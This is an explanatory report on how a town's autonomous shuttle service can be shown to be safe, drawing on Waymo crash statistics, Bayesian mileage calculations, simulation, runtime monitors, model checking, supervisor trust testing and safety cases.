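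Philip Koopman objects to relying on overall rates at all. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a mailing-list post from December 2025, he argued that a good average can hide negligent driving or a transfer of risk from one group to another. Waymo's figures are evidence against the most obvious transfer, to pedestrians and cyclists, since injury crashes fell by 93 per cent for pedestrians and 86 per cent for cyclists. The figures are less informative about negligence, because a car that illegally passes stopped school buses may go a long time before it hits a child.

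#### Deaths

Waymo does not publish a separate comparison for deaths, because its cars have not driven far enough for one to be statistically significant. At the national rate, human drivers would have about three or four deaths in 271.3 million miles. If Waymo's cars were equally deadly, they would have a 2 to 5 per cent chance of having no deaths over that distance. Waymo's record would therefore only just pass a 95 per cent significance test if it included no deaths, and would fail with even one.

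Waymo's cars were in about three crashes that killed or seriously injured someone, compared with 58 expected at the human rate. Most things that prevent serious injuries also prevent deaths, so the cars probably kill fewer people too, but this evidence is indirect and does not show how many fewer.

#### What the record means for the shuttles

This is not evidence that the shuttles are safe, because they run different software in a different country, but it does show how severe the mileage test is. A fleet as good as Waymo's, with 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, would have only a 13 per cent chance of completing 3.0 million miles without an injury crash. To have an 80 per cent chance of demonstrating a rate below one per million miles, it would have to drive roughly 50 million miles, which would take the shuttles 25 years.

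### Adding what the company already knows

Before the shuttles reached the road, the manufacturer tested them on a track, simulated them and checked their code. The failure-free formula leaves out this evidence, but *Bayesian inference* can take account of it. The method starts with a *prior*, which gives the probability of each possible crash rate before the driving begins, and adjusts those probabilities as the miles accumulate.

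Hardly anyone can justify a complete prior, yet when crashes are rare the result depends heavily on it. An assessor who picks a prior for convenience may unknowingly assume that the shuttles are safe. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) uses conservative Bayesian inference, which requires only a partial statement of prior belief, such as "I am 90 per cent confident that the rate is no higher than the manufacturer's goal." Infinitely many priors fit that statement, and the method uses the one that gives the least favourable result.

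Suppose the manufacturer's goal is one injury crash per 2 million miles, which is half the permitted rate and slightly better than Waymo's. If the shuttles have no crashes, the least favourable prior assigns a 90 per cent probability to their just meeting the goal and a 10 per cent probability to their being just worse than the limit of one per million miles.

The odds that the shuttles are good enough therefore start at 9 to 1. Each million miles without a crash multiplies them by 1.65, because a clean million miles is that much likelier for the better fleet (e^(−0.5) divided by e^(−1)). For 95 per cent confidence, the odds must reach 19 to 1, which takes about 1.5 million miles. In general, if θ is the prior confidence and g is the goal:

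n = ln[ C(1 − θ) / ((1 − C)θ) ] / (r − g)

| Confidence in the goal before driving | Crash-free miles for 95% confidence in the limit |
|---|---|
| 10% | 10.3 million |
| 50% | 5.9 million |
| 80% | 3.1 million |
| 90% | 1.5 million |

The simple formula gives 3.0 million miles, so the company benefits from prior evidence only if it starts out more than about 81 per cent confident. Zhao and colleagues found the same pattern for deaths. An assessor who was 90 per cent confident that a car was a hundred times safer than human drivers would need 69 million miles without a death to show that it was at least as safe as human drivers, instead of RAND's 275 million. An assessor who was only 10 per cent confident would need 476 million.

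A crash increases the required distance more under this method. Even a perfect shuttle will sometimes be hit by a careless driver, so suppose the lowest achievable rate is one injury crash per 10 million miles. After one crash, the least favourable prior becomes one in which shuttles that meet the goal have this lowest rate, which would make a crash very surprising. The required distance then rises from 1.5 to 3.4 million miles. This will happen often, because a fleet that exactly met the goal would have about an even chance of a crash in the first 1.5 million miles.

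All these calculations also treat failures as independent, but 40 shuttles that share a faulty update or a power cut may fail together. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) extends the conservative method to such cases and finds that consecutive failures increase the amount of further testing needed.

### When the software or the town changes

Miles driven by one version of the software are evidence about that version. An update might fix several faults and introduce a new one. Waymo pools all its releases in its comparison, on the grounds that splitting the data would leave too little for each. That is reasonable for judging the service as a whole, but a release from last week accounts for almost none of the 271.3 million miles.

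Zhao and colleagues handle an update by asking how confident the assessor is that the new version is no worse than the old one. If she is certain, all the old miles count. Otherwise, some of the old evidence drops away, and the fleet has to make up the difference. Suppose the shuttles have completed their 1.5 million crash-free miles when the manufacturer sends an update:

| Confidence that the update is no worse | Further crash-free miles | Time for the fleet |
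|---|---|---|
| 100% | None | None |
| 99% | 0.7 million | 4 months |
| 95% | 2.3 million | Over 13 months |

The last row is surprising, because the company could have started again from nothing with only 1.5 million miles. But starting again assumes 90 per cent confidence that the new version itself meets the goal, which the company may not have. Confidence that the new version is no worse than its predecessor is a weaker claim, and under this method the 5 per cent doubt greatly increases the mileage required. Zhao and colleagues found the same for deaths, where 80 per cent confidence in an update required 170 million further miles, against 69 million for a fresh start.

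If the company updated its software every month, each version would drive about 167,000 miles before being replaced, too few to demonstrate its reliability. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) concludes that every version needs some road testing. The company can reduce the problem by releasing fewer, larger updates, but it would be foolish to delay a safety fix just to gather more miles on the current version.

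The same arithmetic applies to a new operating domain. If the company takes the shuttles to a neighbouring town with trams, it should be well below 99 per cent confident that they'll be at least as safe there. If it wants to run them in snow, the miles they've already driven are close to useless as evidence, and so are Waymo's, because the cities in its comparison get hardly any snow.

### Evidence that does not come from miles

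The company still has to justify being 90 per cent confident in the first place. Zhao and colleagues suggest looking at what fraction of similar systems, verified in a similar way, later proved free of safety faults. That requires evidence about the design itself.

Fisher and other colleagues later explained which kinds of evidence suit which parts of a system. They divided an autonomous system into three layers. The *reactions* layer responds directly to the surroundings, for example by braking for an obstacle. The *rules* layer applies explicit instructions in normal situations. The *principles* layer takes over when no rule fits or when following one would do harm.

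| Layer | Example in a shuttle | Suitable evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactions | Braking when a child runs out | Simulation, tests on real hardware, monitors while driving | The simulator may be wrong, and rare events may be missing from it |
| Rules | Waiting at dead traffic lights | Mathematical proof | The proof covers a simplified model and trusts the cameras |
| Principles | Deciding whether to break a rule for an ambulance | Proof that the software keeps to stated priorities | The priorities may be wrong or incomplete |

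#### Simulating reactions

Proof rarely works for a bottom layer that relies on neural networks. *A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy* (Hobbs, Bissonnette and colleagues, 2026) notes that the methods for verifying neural networks work only for simple systems over short periods. It also describes a "trust gap", in which nobody trusts a system enough to run the tests that would justify trusting it.

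Their remedy is to make the tests more realistic in stages. In the case of a shuttle, the manufacturer first runs the driving software in a simple simulated street, then in a detailed one. Next it moves the software to the shuttle's own computer, which is slower than the one in the laboratory, and connects that computer to the simulation. It then adds real brakes and steering motors, and finally tests a whole shuttle on a track. Each stage can reveal faults that the one before could not, such as a braking command that arrives late because the computer is busy.

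The simulation has to respond to what the software does. A recording of an old journey shows what the cameras captured when the shuttle braked at a particular moment. If the new software brakes half a second later, the recording cannot show whether the shuttle would have hit anyone.

Simulation can produce rare dangerous events on demand. Suppose that pedestrians step out from behind parked vehicles, close to a passing shuttle, once every 20,000 miles. The manufacturer simulates 100,000 such encounters, with the pedestrian's speed and distance varying as they do in the town, and the shuttle hits the pedestrian in 200 of them. The chance of a collision is 0.2 per cent per encounter, or one collision per 10 million miles, a tenth of the Injuries limit. A shuttle would have to drive 2 billion miles on the road to have 100,000 such encounters.

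The accuracy of the result depends on the inputs. If people step out three times as often on market days as the simulation assumes, the estimate for those days is a third of what it should be. If the simulated tyres grip wet cobbles better than real ones do, the shuttle stops in time in the simulation but not on the road. The manufacturer can check the simulated brakes against track tests, and regulators have their own ways of testing whether a simulation is credible. But nobody can simulate an event that they haven't thought of and that the simulator can't generate.

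A simulation can also leave out part of the system. *TeraSim* (2025) tested the planning software in Autoware Universe, an open-source driving system, in realistic simulated traffic. The software crashed about once every 240 miles, roughly 2,000 times as often as a human driver. But the testers gave it perfect information about the objects around it, so they did not test its perception. This makes the bad result more convincing, because the software would probably have crashed even more often with real cameras. If it had done well, the omission would have seriously weakened the result.

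Waymo had little evidence about deaths, so it used simulation. It reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the drivers with its software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had initiated it, and 82 per cent when it replaced the other driver. This is useful evidence that the software would not repeat fatal human mistakes. The simulations can't reveal deaths that only a machine would cause, because records of human crashes don't include them.

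#### Monitors that watch while the shuttle drives

A *runtime monitor* checks the driving software's planned actions during the journey and blocks the dangerous ones. For example, if the software plans to continue at 20 mph, the monitor compares the stopping distance with the gap ahead. If the gap is too short, it hands control to a simple backup that stops the shuttle. The monitor can be far simpler than the software it supervises, so engineers have a realistic chance of proving that its code is correct, which is one of the better reasons for high prior confidence.

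The company also needs to know how often the monitor is wrong. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) uses an invented log to show how to measure this. In one entry, the monitor lets a car continue at about 32 mph although an object is 21 metres ahead and the gap is closing at 16 mph. Later tracking data show that the monitor should have intervened, so the assessor records a missed alarm.

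False alarms are harder to identify. If the monitor brakes and no crash follows, the braking may have prevented one or may have been unnecessary. The assessor has to use data from just before the braking to reconstruct what would have happened without it, and the reconstruction can be wrong.

In Salako and Muhammad's example, the monitor makes 50,000 decisions, including two missed alarms and two false ones. A log that recorded only "four failures" would give an accuracy of 99.992 per cent, but it would not distinguish four false alarms, which might bruise some passengers, from four missed alarms, which might cause four collisions. The two missed alarms are also hard to judge without knowing how many real dangers there were. If only ten of the 50,000 decisions called for braking, the monitor missed a fifth of them.

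Salako and Muhammad show that an assessor who assumes the worst about a vague log can still reach dangerously optimistic conclusions, because an assumption that is pessimistic for one calculation may not be pessimistic for another. The company therefore asks the manufacturer to log the two kinds of error separately from the first day.

A monitor fails completely if it depends on the same faulty information as the driving software. If both use one camera and low sun blinds it, the driving software does not detect a pedestrian, and the monitor has no data showing that driving on is unsafe. Giving the monitor its own radar helps, as long as the radar does not fail in the same conditions.

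#### Proving a rule

The shuttles' exception for dead traffic lights is well suited to proof, because it involves only a few facts. Leaving aside the speed limit, which needs a property of its own, it says:

*At every moment, if the shuttle starts to cross, then either a supervisor has approved, or nobody has answered, 45 seconds have passed and the junction is clear.*

*Model checking* is a method in which a program explores every situation that a model of the system can reach. It either confirms that the property always holds or produces a sequence of events that breaks it. Suppose the manufacturer's programmers wrote two instructions: cross if the supervisor approves, and cross if the timer has reached 45 seconds and the junction is clear. There are few enough cases to check by hand:

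| Supervisor's answer | Under 45 seconds | After 45 seconds, not clear | After 45 seconds, clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | May cross | May cross | May cross |
| None yet | Waits | Waits | May cross |
| Refused | Waits | Waits | **May cross** |

The last case violates the property. A supervisor refuses after 30 seconds because she can see an ambulance approaching, but the timer keeps running. Fifteen seconds later the junction looks clear, and the shuttle sets off against her instructions. An ordinary test of the timer would probably miss this, because a tester would naturally try only approval and silence. Making a refusal cancel the timer would fix the problem.

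A model checker also examines the order of events. It could find, for example, that the shuttle keeps an approval in memory after one junction and uses it at the next. Unlike a simulation, it checks every possible run of the model, so if it finds no fault, the model contains none that would violate the property.

The real shuttle may still have a fault, because the model is a simplification. It assumes that a refusal reaches the shuttle as soon as the supervisor presses the button. If the phone network takes two seconds, she can refuse after 44 seconds and the shuttle can start to cross at 45, before her answer arrives. The company could have the console stop accepting answers after 43 seconds, but that works only if no message ever takes more than two seconds. Engineers would have to test this by measuring delays on the actual network, so the proof would depend on their measurements.

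The word "clear" leaves a bigger gap. The model checker treats it as a fact, but the shuttle relies on perception software that can be wrong. If the cameras miss a dark motorcycle, the shuttle follows the rule exactly and drives into the motorcycle's path. Fisher's earlier proof about an unmanned aircraft had the same limit, since it did not establish whether the software's beliefs were true. Nobody can write a complete mathematical description of what a motorcycle looks like, so the company has to measure how often the cameras miss one, which is difficult because misses are rare.

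#### Principles

Suppose an ambulance is stuck behind a shuttle that can make room only by crossing a solid line. The shuttle's rules forbid this without approval, and the phone connection has failed. If the shuttle's software states its priorities explicitly, for example that saving a life matters more than obeying road markings, a model checker can confirm that the software never reverses them, but not that the priorities are right or that the vehicle behind is really an ambulance. Fisher and colleagues knew of no proposals for testing this layer.

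The company therefore keeps the layer almost empty. A shuttle that finds no rule for its situation stops and asks a supervisor, and stays there if it cannot reach one. This behaviour is easy to prove, but it may leave the ambulance stuck. When the connection works, it also leaves the hardest decisions to four people, whose reliability a model checker cannot examine.

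## Testing the human-machine team and its trust

When a shuttle needs to cross a solid line, it proposes the manoeuvre and a supervisor decides whether to allow it. The manufacturer can measure how often the proposals are safe, and the company can check how well its supervisors know the rules. Neither result predicts how well the shuttle and supervisor will perform together, because a supervisor can approve the shuttle's mistakes or overrule it when it is right.

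### A team that does worse than its machine

Suppose a machine makes 100 recommendations, of which 90 are right. An operator accepts or rejects each one. The outcome is right if she accepts a right recommendation or rejects a wrong one.

| | Machine right | Machine wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator accepts | 80 | 7 | 87 |
| Operator rejects | 10 | 3 | 13 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

The operator makes the team less accurate than the machine alone, even though she accepts 87 per cent of its recommendations and it is 90 per cent reliable. The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) calls trust properly calibrated when a person's "reliance on the system matches the system's performance", and these similar rates appear to meet that definition. Out of 100 recommendations, however, she corrects three of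 the machine's ten mistakes but rejects ten correct recommendations, so the team is right 83 times (80 + 3), while the machine alone would be right 90 times.

The averages match, but she relies on the machine in the wrong cases. She accepts 89 per cent of the right recommendations and 70 per cent of the wrong ones, so she can barely tell them apart. If she had chosen 87 recommendations to accept at random, the team would still have been right about 80 times.

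Let *p* be the machine's reliability, *h* the share of right recommendations she rejects, and *c* the share of wrong ones she catches. The team's accuracy is then:

p(1 − h) + (1 − p)c

This is higher than p only if c/h is greater than p/(1 − p). With a machine that is 90 per cent reliable, she must be more than nine times as likely to reject a wrong recommendation as a right one. In the example she is 2.7 times as likely. With a machine that is 99 per cent reliable, the threshold rises from nine to 99, so a more reliable machine is harder for a human checker to improve on.

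That calculation gives all mistakes equal weight, which makes no sense for a shuttle, because rejecting a safe crossing causes a delay while approving an unsafe one may put someone in hospital. If a wrong approval is *k* times as bad as a wrong rejection, the machine alone does 10*k* units of harm and the team does 7*k* + 10. The team does less harm if *k* is above 3.3, so the operator may be worth having even though she lowers the accuracy.

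The company's Supervisors requirement has separate thresholds for safe and unsafe manoeuvres, so a matching average is not enough to meet it. At the rates in the example, a supervisor would approve about 89 of the 100 safe manoeuvres in the drill, just under the threshold of 90, and reject only 6 of the 20 unsafe ones, far below the threshold of 19.

### Tasks, participants and planned failures

A companion volume, the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025), covers machines that act on their own in the physical world. Both guidebooks offer advice to military test teams, but most of it would also suit a shuttle company.

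The tasks should cover every way people and the machine share control. According to the guidebook on autonomous systems, if a person must approve each action, testers should check that the interface lets her make an informed decision. If she only monitors the system, they should check that it alerts her to trouble and that she responds effectively. They should also test the machine working alone, the switches between these arrangements, and cases where a human should step in but doesn't. At dead traffic lights, the shuttle decides for itself if the supervisor hasn't answered within 45 seconds, so the company runs this task with supervisors who answer after 40 seconds, after 44 seconds and not at all.

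The participants should be the people who will do the job. The Department of Defense's guidebook on AI-enabled systems warns against using engineers, contractors or "golden" crews to assess training. The company uses supervisors from its own rota, including new recruits and people at the end of a night shift.

The Pedestrians trial needs volunteers who have never encountered a shuttle, but it should also invite them back. *Dynamic Calibration of Trust and Trustworthiness in AI-Enabled Systems* (Liebherr, Enkel and colleagues, 2024) points out that a person's trust and a system's trustworthiness both change over time. Someone who has seen a shuttle stop for her ten times may no longer look before she steps out.

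The testers then plan how the machine will fail. One way to find plausible failures is *system-theoretic process analysis*, in which analysts work out what happens if a command is missing, comes when it shouldn't, comes at the wrong moment or in the wrong order, or lasts too long or too short a time. They do this for each command in the system. The Department of Defense's guidebook on autonomous systems describes a team that applied the method to an uncrewed aircraft flown by a neural network. The aircraft had already gone through the mandatory safety processes, but the team found 50 more safety-critical issues and made 49 changes to the flight-test procedures. Some of the handovers between human and software were ambiguous.

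The shuttle company's list of planned failures includes a frozen video feed, a lost connection, and a high-confidence proposal to pass a van that hides a cyclist. For each, the testers check whether the console shows the problem clearly and whether the supervisor notices it.

The frequency of failures also matters. In the drill, one manoeuvre in six is unsafe, so a supervisor expects trouble. Each supervisor handles about five requests an hour, so if the rate on the road were one in 200, she would see an unsafe proposal about once every 40 hours, or roughly once in a working week. A drill at that rate would take about 800 hours to show her 20 unsafe proposals.

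The company compromises with a second test, in which four supervisors each work five simulated eight-hour shifts with one unsafe proposal hidden in each shift, for a total of 20. If they catch 19 in the drill but only 14 during the shifts, they know how to judge a manoeuvre but lose concentration when nothing goes wrong for hours. Five proposals per supervisor are too few to rank the supervisors individually.

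### What to measure

Questionnaires are the cheapest way to measure trust. On a widely used scale that Jian and colleagues published in 2000, people rate 12 statements about an automated system, for example that it is reliable or that they are wary of it. On Schaefer's 14-item scale, from 2016, they estimate what percentage of the time a robot will behave in certain ways. Comparing that percentage with the robot's actual reliability would repeat the mistake of comparing 87 with 90.

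People also interpret trust survey questions differently. Webb and Hunt (2026), in *Active Trust Management for Successful Human-Robot Teaming*, cite research by Chita-Tegmark and colleagues, who found that people picture robots in different ways, define words differently and find some items ambiguous. A clear briefing helps. *Sensitivity of Self-Report Measures of Trust in Human-Autonomy Teaming* (2025) raises the further concern that surveys designed for human colleagues or simple automation may miss features specific to human-machine teams. Webb and Hunt also advise against using pop-up surveys during real missions, where they would be a nuisance at best.

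**Reliance and intervention** appear in the console's log, which records how often a supervisor approves, refuses or takes longer than usual. The log doesn't record her reasons. She may approve quickly because she trusts the shuttle, because nine other shuttles are waiting, or because her manager complains about delays.

The log is most useful when testers separate cases of too little reliance on the machine from cases of too much. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of people answering questions with help from AI, measured both. The participants missed 3.9 per cent of their opportunities to benefit from the AI, and it misled them on 1.7 per cent. The paper also cites a systematic review that found too little reliance to be more common than too much, so a test that looks only for overreliance may miss the more common problem.

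**Physiological signals** include heart rate, sweating, brain activity and eye movements. Researchers can measure them continuously without interrupting people's work to ask questions. In one study that Webb and Hunt cite, people who trusted an automated agent more had a smaller rise in heart rate when it was involved in an accident. But heart rate can also rise because a situation is dangerous, and Webb and Hunt suggest using it to detect that too. Eye movements are equally hard to interpret, since a long stare might mean that a person feels secure or uncertain. Some of the equipment is also too intrusive for everyday work.

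**Workload** needs measuring both on a normal day, when a supervisor is busy for about ten minutes an hour, and during a simulated power cut. A low score can mean that the supervisor finds the job easy because they have stopped checking the video.

**Situation awareness** means noticing what is happening, understanding it and predicting what comes next. The Department of Defense's guidebook on AI-enabled systems calls for measures that go beyond self-report, since an operator can't report a cyclist she didn't see. The company can pause the simulator, blank the screen, and ask her where the cyclist was and what the shuttle will do next. The second question also tests whether she knows the shuttle's limits. However, each pause interrupts her work and hints at what to watch for afterwards.

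**Team outcome**, the share of manoeuvres that end well, matters most to the town, but it is a poor guide by itself because tests cover so few of the situations that can arise. The same guidebook therefore tells testers to check whether good decisions had valid reasons. A supervisor who refuses an unsafe crossing only because she refuses everything after midnight gets the right result, but the test should not credit her judgement. The company asks supervisors to name the hazard each time they refuse.

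### Comparisons and pass marks

A team's score should be compared with how well the machine and the human each do alone. In the drill, a shuttle that carried out every proposal would be right 100 times out of 120. A supervisor who only just passes is right 109 times (90 + 19), so she improves on the shuttle. The company also needs to test her with the scene visible on the console but the shuttle's proposal hidden. If she then gets 112 right, seeing the proposal is making her less accurate.

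To make the comparison fair, half the supervisors start with the proposals hidden and half with them visible. Each group then sees mirror-image versions of the same scenes, so that nobody can rely on memory. The company can use the same method to test whether supervisors judge better when the shuttle explains why it proposes to cross. Explanations may not help, since *AI, Take the Wheel* cites research in which they sometimes led people to defer blindly to the AI.

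The company fixed its pass marks before the test, but with only 20 unsafe manoeuvres in the drill, chance can strongly affect the result. A supervisor who misses one unsafe manoeuvre in ten over the long run has a 39 per cent chance of catching at least 19 of the 20. If she may retake the drill twice, her chance of passing that part rises to 77 per cent. With 60 unsafe manoeuvres and three misses allowed, her chance on a single attempt would be 14 per cent. The company chooses to keep the short drill, require extra training before any retake, and add up each supervisor's results over the years.

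Supervisors may also learn to pass the drill without getting better at the job. The Department of Defense's guidebook on autonomous systems cites Goodhart's law, which holds that a measurement stops being informative once people aim for it. A supervisor who knows that exactly 20 manoeuvres are unsafe can keep count, so the company adds some that it does not score.

The pass marks also have to make sense on the road. If the shuttles average 10 mph, they make about 100,000 requests a year. Suppose that each request contains one proposal, that one in 200 is unsafe, and that every supervisor performs exactly at the pass mark:

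| In a year | Unsafe proposals | Safe proposals |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 25 | 89,550 |
| Refused | 475 | 9,950 |

For every unsafe manoeuvre the supervisors stop, they needlessly refuse about 21 safe ones. They stop 475 unsafe manoeuvres and approve 25. The Injuries requirement allows only two injury collisions a year from all causes, so the shuttle's automatic braking has to prevent harm in nearly all of those 25 cases. The company can test whether the braking does this by deliberately approving unsafe proposals in simulation.

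The guidebook on autonomous systems also recommends *task-based certification*, in which a system earns approval for one task at a time, much as human trainees do. The company could let supervisors approve solid-line crossings once the team passes the test for those, and add junctions with dead traffic lights only after it passes there too. Each task would need its own large enough set of unsafe cases, because testing four kinds of manoeuvre with only five unsafe cases each would reveal little about any of them.

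### What experiments have found

*Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams* (Kalluri, 2026) simulated teams of five people and five robots for the equivalent of about 33 hours, and ran each of five scenarios 50 times. The people are software agents whose trust goes up or down by set rules as they see robots succeed and fail.

| Scenario | Robot reliability setting | Trust at start (0–100) | Trust at end | Tasks that succeeded |
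|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 70% | 50 | 58.6 | 50.8% |
| Trust recovery | 90% | 20 | 38.2 | 63.8% |
| High workload | 70% | 50 | 61.4 | 50.9% |
| Unreliable robot | 40% | 70 | 73.2 | 33.4% |
| Optimal | 82% | 50 | 62.6 | 57.0% |

The least reliable robots ended up with the most trust, and Kalluri warns that people can go on trusting a machine that keeps failing. But these robots ranked highest largely because trust in them started higher. It started at 70 and rose by only 3 points, while trust in the most reliable robots started at 20 and rose by 18. When Kalluri varied one factor at a time, reliability had the largest effect on trust.

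The rise in trust is still odd, because two-thirds of the tasks failed. The simulated people may be too forgiving. Kalluri cites a meta-analysis of experiments with real people in which failures reduced trust about 1.5 times as much as successes raised it. In the simulation, total losses of trust never exceeded 0.55 times total gains. The model also reproduced only four of the eight effects that Kalluri checked against that meta-analysis. The simulation is reasonable evidence that trust can be high when performance is poor, but weak evidence of how often this happens.

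Kalluri's measure of calibration is roughly the gap between average trust and the robots' reliability setting. Like the comparison of 87 and 90 per cent, it can't show whether people trusted the robots on the right tasks.

#### Moving in step with a robot

Webb and Hunt report a 2024 experiment with 22 people. Each worked with two wheeled robots on a simulated search in a space of about 200 square metres, while an ultrasound system tracked everyone's movements. In one condition, the experimenters cut off communication with the robots for a time. The participants completed Schaefer's questionnaire before and after.

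Changes in trust correlated with how closely a participant's movements were synchronised with those of the robot she used most. The researchers suspect that the interruption damaged trust, which made coordination harder, but they also suggest that moving in step can build trust. A correlation among 22 people can't show which came first. The interviews show how much a robot's silence can matter. One participant complained that the robot had not come to help and added, "If that was a real gas leak, I'd be dead."

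If the finding holds up, movement could give early warning of declining trust without anyone filling in a form. This might be useful for a carebot, which shares a room with its user, but not for the shuttle supervisors, who sit in an office. The silence is still relevant to them, because a shuttle can lose its connection, and the console should show this at once.

#### Soldiers and AI weapons

Experiments with working operators are scarcer. In 2023 the US Department of Defense set up the Center for Calibrated Trust Measurement and Evaluation to find ways of assuring that AI systems are trustworthy, with an emphasis on how people interact with them. As part of this work, Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues, in *Trust in AI and Autonomous Systems*, measured trust among more than 80 soldiers during table-top exercises, mock battles, simulations and engineering trials.

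Mezzacappa and colleagues wrote a questionnaire specifically for AI weapons. They also joined soldiers on a live exercise with real equipment, recorded the problems that arose between people and machines, and then built a virtual version with the same terrain, controllers and systems. Testers can discover unexpected problems in a live exercise and then repeat them under controlled conditions in a simulation. The work concentrates on these methods of collecting data, so it is a better guide to running a test than to how well soldiers calibrate their trust.

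The centre's April 2025 guidebook gives recommendations for developing and testing lethal autonomous weapons that use machine learning. According to *CaTE guidebook publication details and scope* (2026), it emphasises both the system's trustworthiness and its operator's trust. The Department of Defense's guidebook on autonomous systems leaves military leaders to manage differences in trust that come from experience, training and personality.

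The shuttle company can copy the two-stage method cheaply by recording a difficult market day, rebuilding the street in its simulator, and running every supervisor through the same 20 minutes.

### Whether to require trust at all

The company's Supervisors and Pedestrians requirements both aim for calibrated trust, but they count approvals, refusals and people who step off the kerb, and don't mention feelings. One could go further and drop the word "trust", on the grounds that only reliance causes or prevents harm. For example, a supervisor who dislikes the shuttles but judges every proposal correctly is doing her job.

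Trust still matters where people can choose whether to use a system. A supervisor has to deal with each request during a drill, but at work she can refuse when in doubt, or resign. Passengers can drive instead of taking the shuttle. Razin and Alexander (2024), in *Developing AI Trust*, therefore urge defence testers to examine how people come to trust the technology, as well as the technology itself. A trust questionnaire can help the shuttle company explain a bad test result, but a high score should not make up for one.

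Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, object to calibrated trust as a general aim, even when testers measure it through reliance. They describe a hiker at a fork in a foggy trail, with a storm on the way. An AI tool recommends the left-hand path because it is shorter, which is true. The hiker takes it, finds no trees to shelter under, slips on the wet ground and injures her head. Her trust matched the tool's accuracy, but the length of the path was only part of the problem. She might have done better to wait, turn back or ask someone with more experience.

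Benk and Sokol argue that calibration assumes that somebody can say which answers are correct, that this standard stays the same, and that everyone already knows the goals and options. These conditions hold in what decision theorists call a *small world*, where people can list the possible states and outcomes. In a *large world* they can't, and Benk and Sokol think that researchers often turn large-world problems into artificial small-world ones so that the answers can be scored. The two propose that AI help people work out their goals and choose a strategy, as well as recommend an option.

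Benk and Sokol dispute the view that calibration only needs better mathematics. Guo and colleagues have used statistical decision theory to define good reliance by comparing people with an ideal decision-maker, but Benk and Sokol argue that this works only once somebody has specified what each outcome is worth. Hullman and colleagues found that many experiments leave the decision problem underspecified, and argued that such studies can describe what people do but cannot rigorously judge how well they do it. Benk and Sokol accept the finding but not the conclusion, because it would exclude the cases that interest them most.

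They don't claim that trust is irrelevant, and they acknowledge that judging a decision by its process is difficult. Most people would find it absurd to call the hiker's choice a success. They also offer no test that a company could use now. Still, their distinction helps in deciding what a drill can cover. Crossing a solid line to pass a van is close to a small-world decision, and the simulator can play out the manoeuvre and show whether it was safe. An ambulance stuck behind a shuttle in a crowded market is different, because the supervisor may need to do something that her console doesn't offer.

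Webb and Hunt propose another aim, *satisficing* trust, which is trust that is good enough for the task. The amount required changes with the situation. A slow robot mapping an empty building needs little trust and can work alone. An unreliable drone near civilians needs more trust than it is likely to have, so a person should take greater control. If trust falls short, the team can try to raise it, for example by having the robot explain itself, or reduce the need for it by giving the robot less autonomy. If people trust the robot too much, it can warn them of its limits.

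Adjusting the machine's autonomy is the most practical part of the proposal, because it works even if users' trust doesn't change. Raising trust is riskier, because a robot that apologises well may win back a user's confidence without performing any better. The framework also depends on estimating trust during a mission from signals such as heart rate and movement, which are still too ambiguous for that. Requiring a minimum level of trust does not prevent users from trusting the machine too much, since the operator who accepted seven of the ten wrong recommendations had enough trust to keep the work moving.

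The company therefore keeps its two-sided thresholds but changes the supervisors' console, which currently lets them only approve or refuse. Supervisors who only just met the pass mark would refuse 9,950 safe manoeuvres a year, and each refusal could leave a shuttle standing in a traffic lane. The Stops requirement allows 200 breaches, so no more than about one refusal in 50 may leave a shuttle there. The company adds a third button, which tells the shuttle to pull in at the nearest safe place, and a fourth, which brings a colleague into the decision. It also adds to the drill ten scenes in which neither approving nor refusing is a good answer. A panel of experienced supervisors and a road-safety officer reviews how each supervisor handles these scenes, without applying a pass mark, and asks what she was trying to achieve.

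## Building one argument from the evidence

The shuttle company now has crash simulations, a proof about dead traffic lights, drill scores and a contract with the manufacturer. Given only these, a regulator would have to work out which result supports which requirement and which assumptions each result depends on. An assurance case sets this out in a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptable for a stated use. Engineers call it a safety case when the claim is about safety. *LLMs as Judges* (Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2025) traces the use of such cases back more than fifty years, and the UN's new rules for automated driving call for one.

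### The parts of a case

This is how the parts would look for the Stops requirement, which limits how often a shuttle may block a traffic lane for more than 60 seconds:

| Part | Purpose | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | States something that is either true or false | The fleet breaks the Stops rule no more than 200 times a year. |
| Context | Fixes where the claim applies | Mapped town streets without snow, at up to 20 mph, over 2 million miles a year |
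| Argument | Explains why the points beneath the claim are enough to establish it | A halted shuttle either solves the problem itself or asks a supervisor, so the claim holds if both are quick enough. |
| Evidence | Supplies facts that a reader can check | Simulation results and timings from the supervisors' drill |
| Assumption | Marks what the writers accept without proving it here | A supervisor decides within 30 seconds of picking up a request. |
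| Defeater | Gives a reason to doubt any of the other parts | Supervisors may be slower on the road than in the drill. |

Some defeaters *rebut* a claim by giving grounds to think it false. A log with 300 breaches in a year would rebut this one. Others *undercut* a claim by discrediting the evidence for it. If the drill's clock turned out to be faulty, the claim might still be true, but the company would have lost its evidence.

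Engineers usually draw a case as a tree with the main claim at the top. In Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), the most widely used format, claims are rectangles, arguments are parallelograms and pieces of evidence are circles. Arrows with black heads connect a claim to its support, while arrows with white heads connect it to its context and assumptions. A hollow diamond marks an unfinished part.

The main alternative, Claims-Arguments-Evidence (CAE), has only the three elements in its name. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the argument as a rule that connects what people know or assume to the claim they are examining. CAE is quicker to learn, but writers usually have to put context and assumptions into the wording of the claims, where readers can easily miss them.

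### A case for one learned component

Suppose the shuttles detect pedestrians with a neural network. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) sets out six stages for building a safety case for such a component. At each stage, engineers fill in a standard argument pattern, and the completed patterns together form the safety case.

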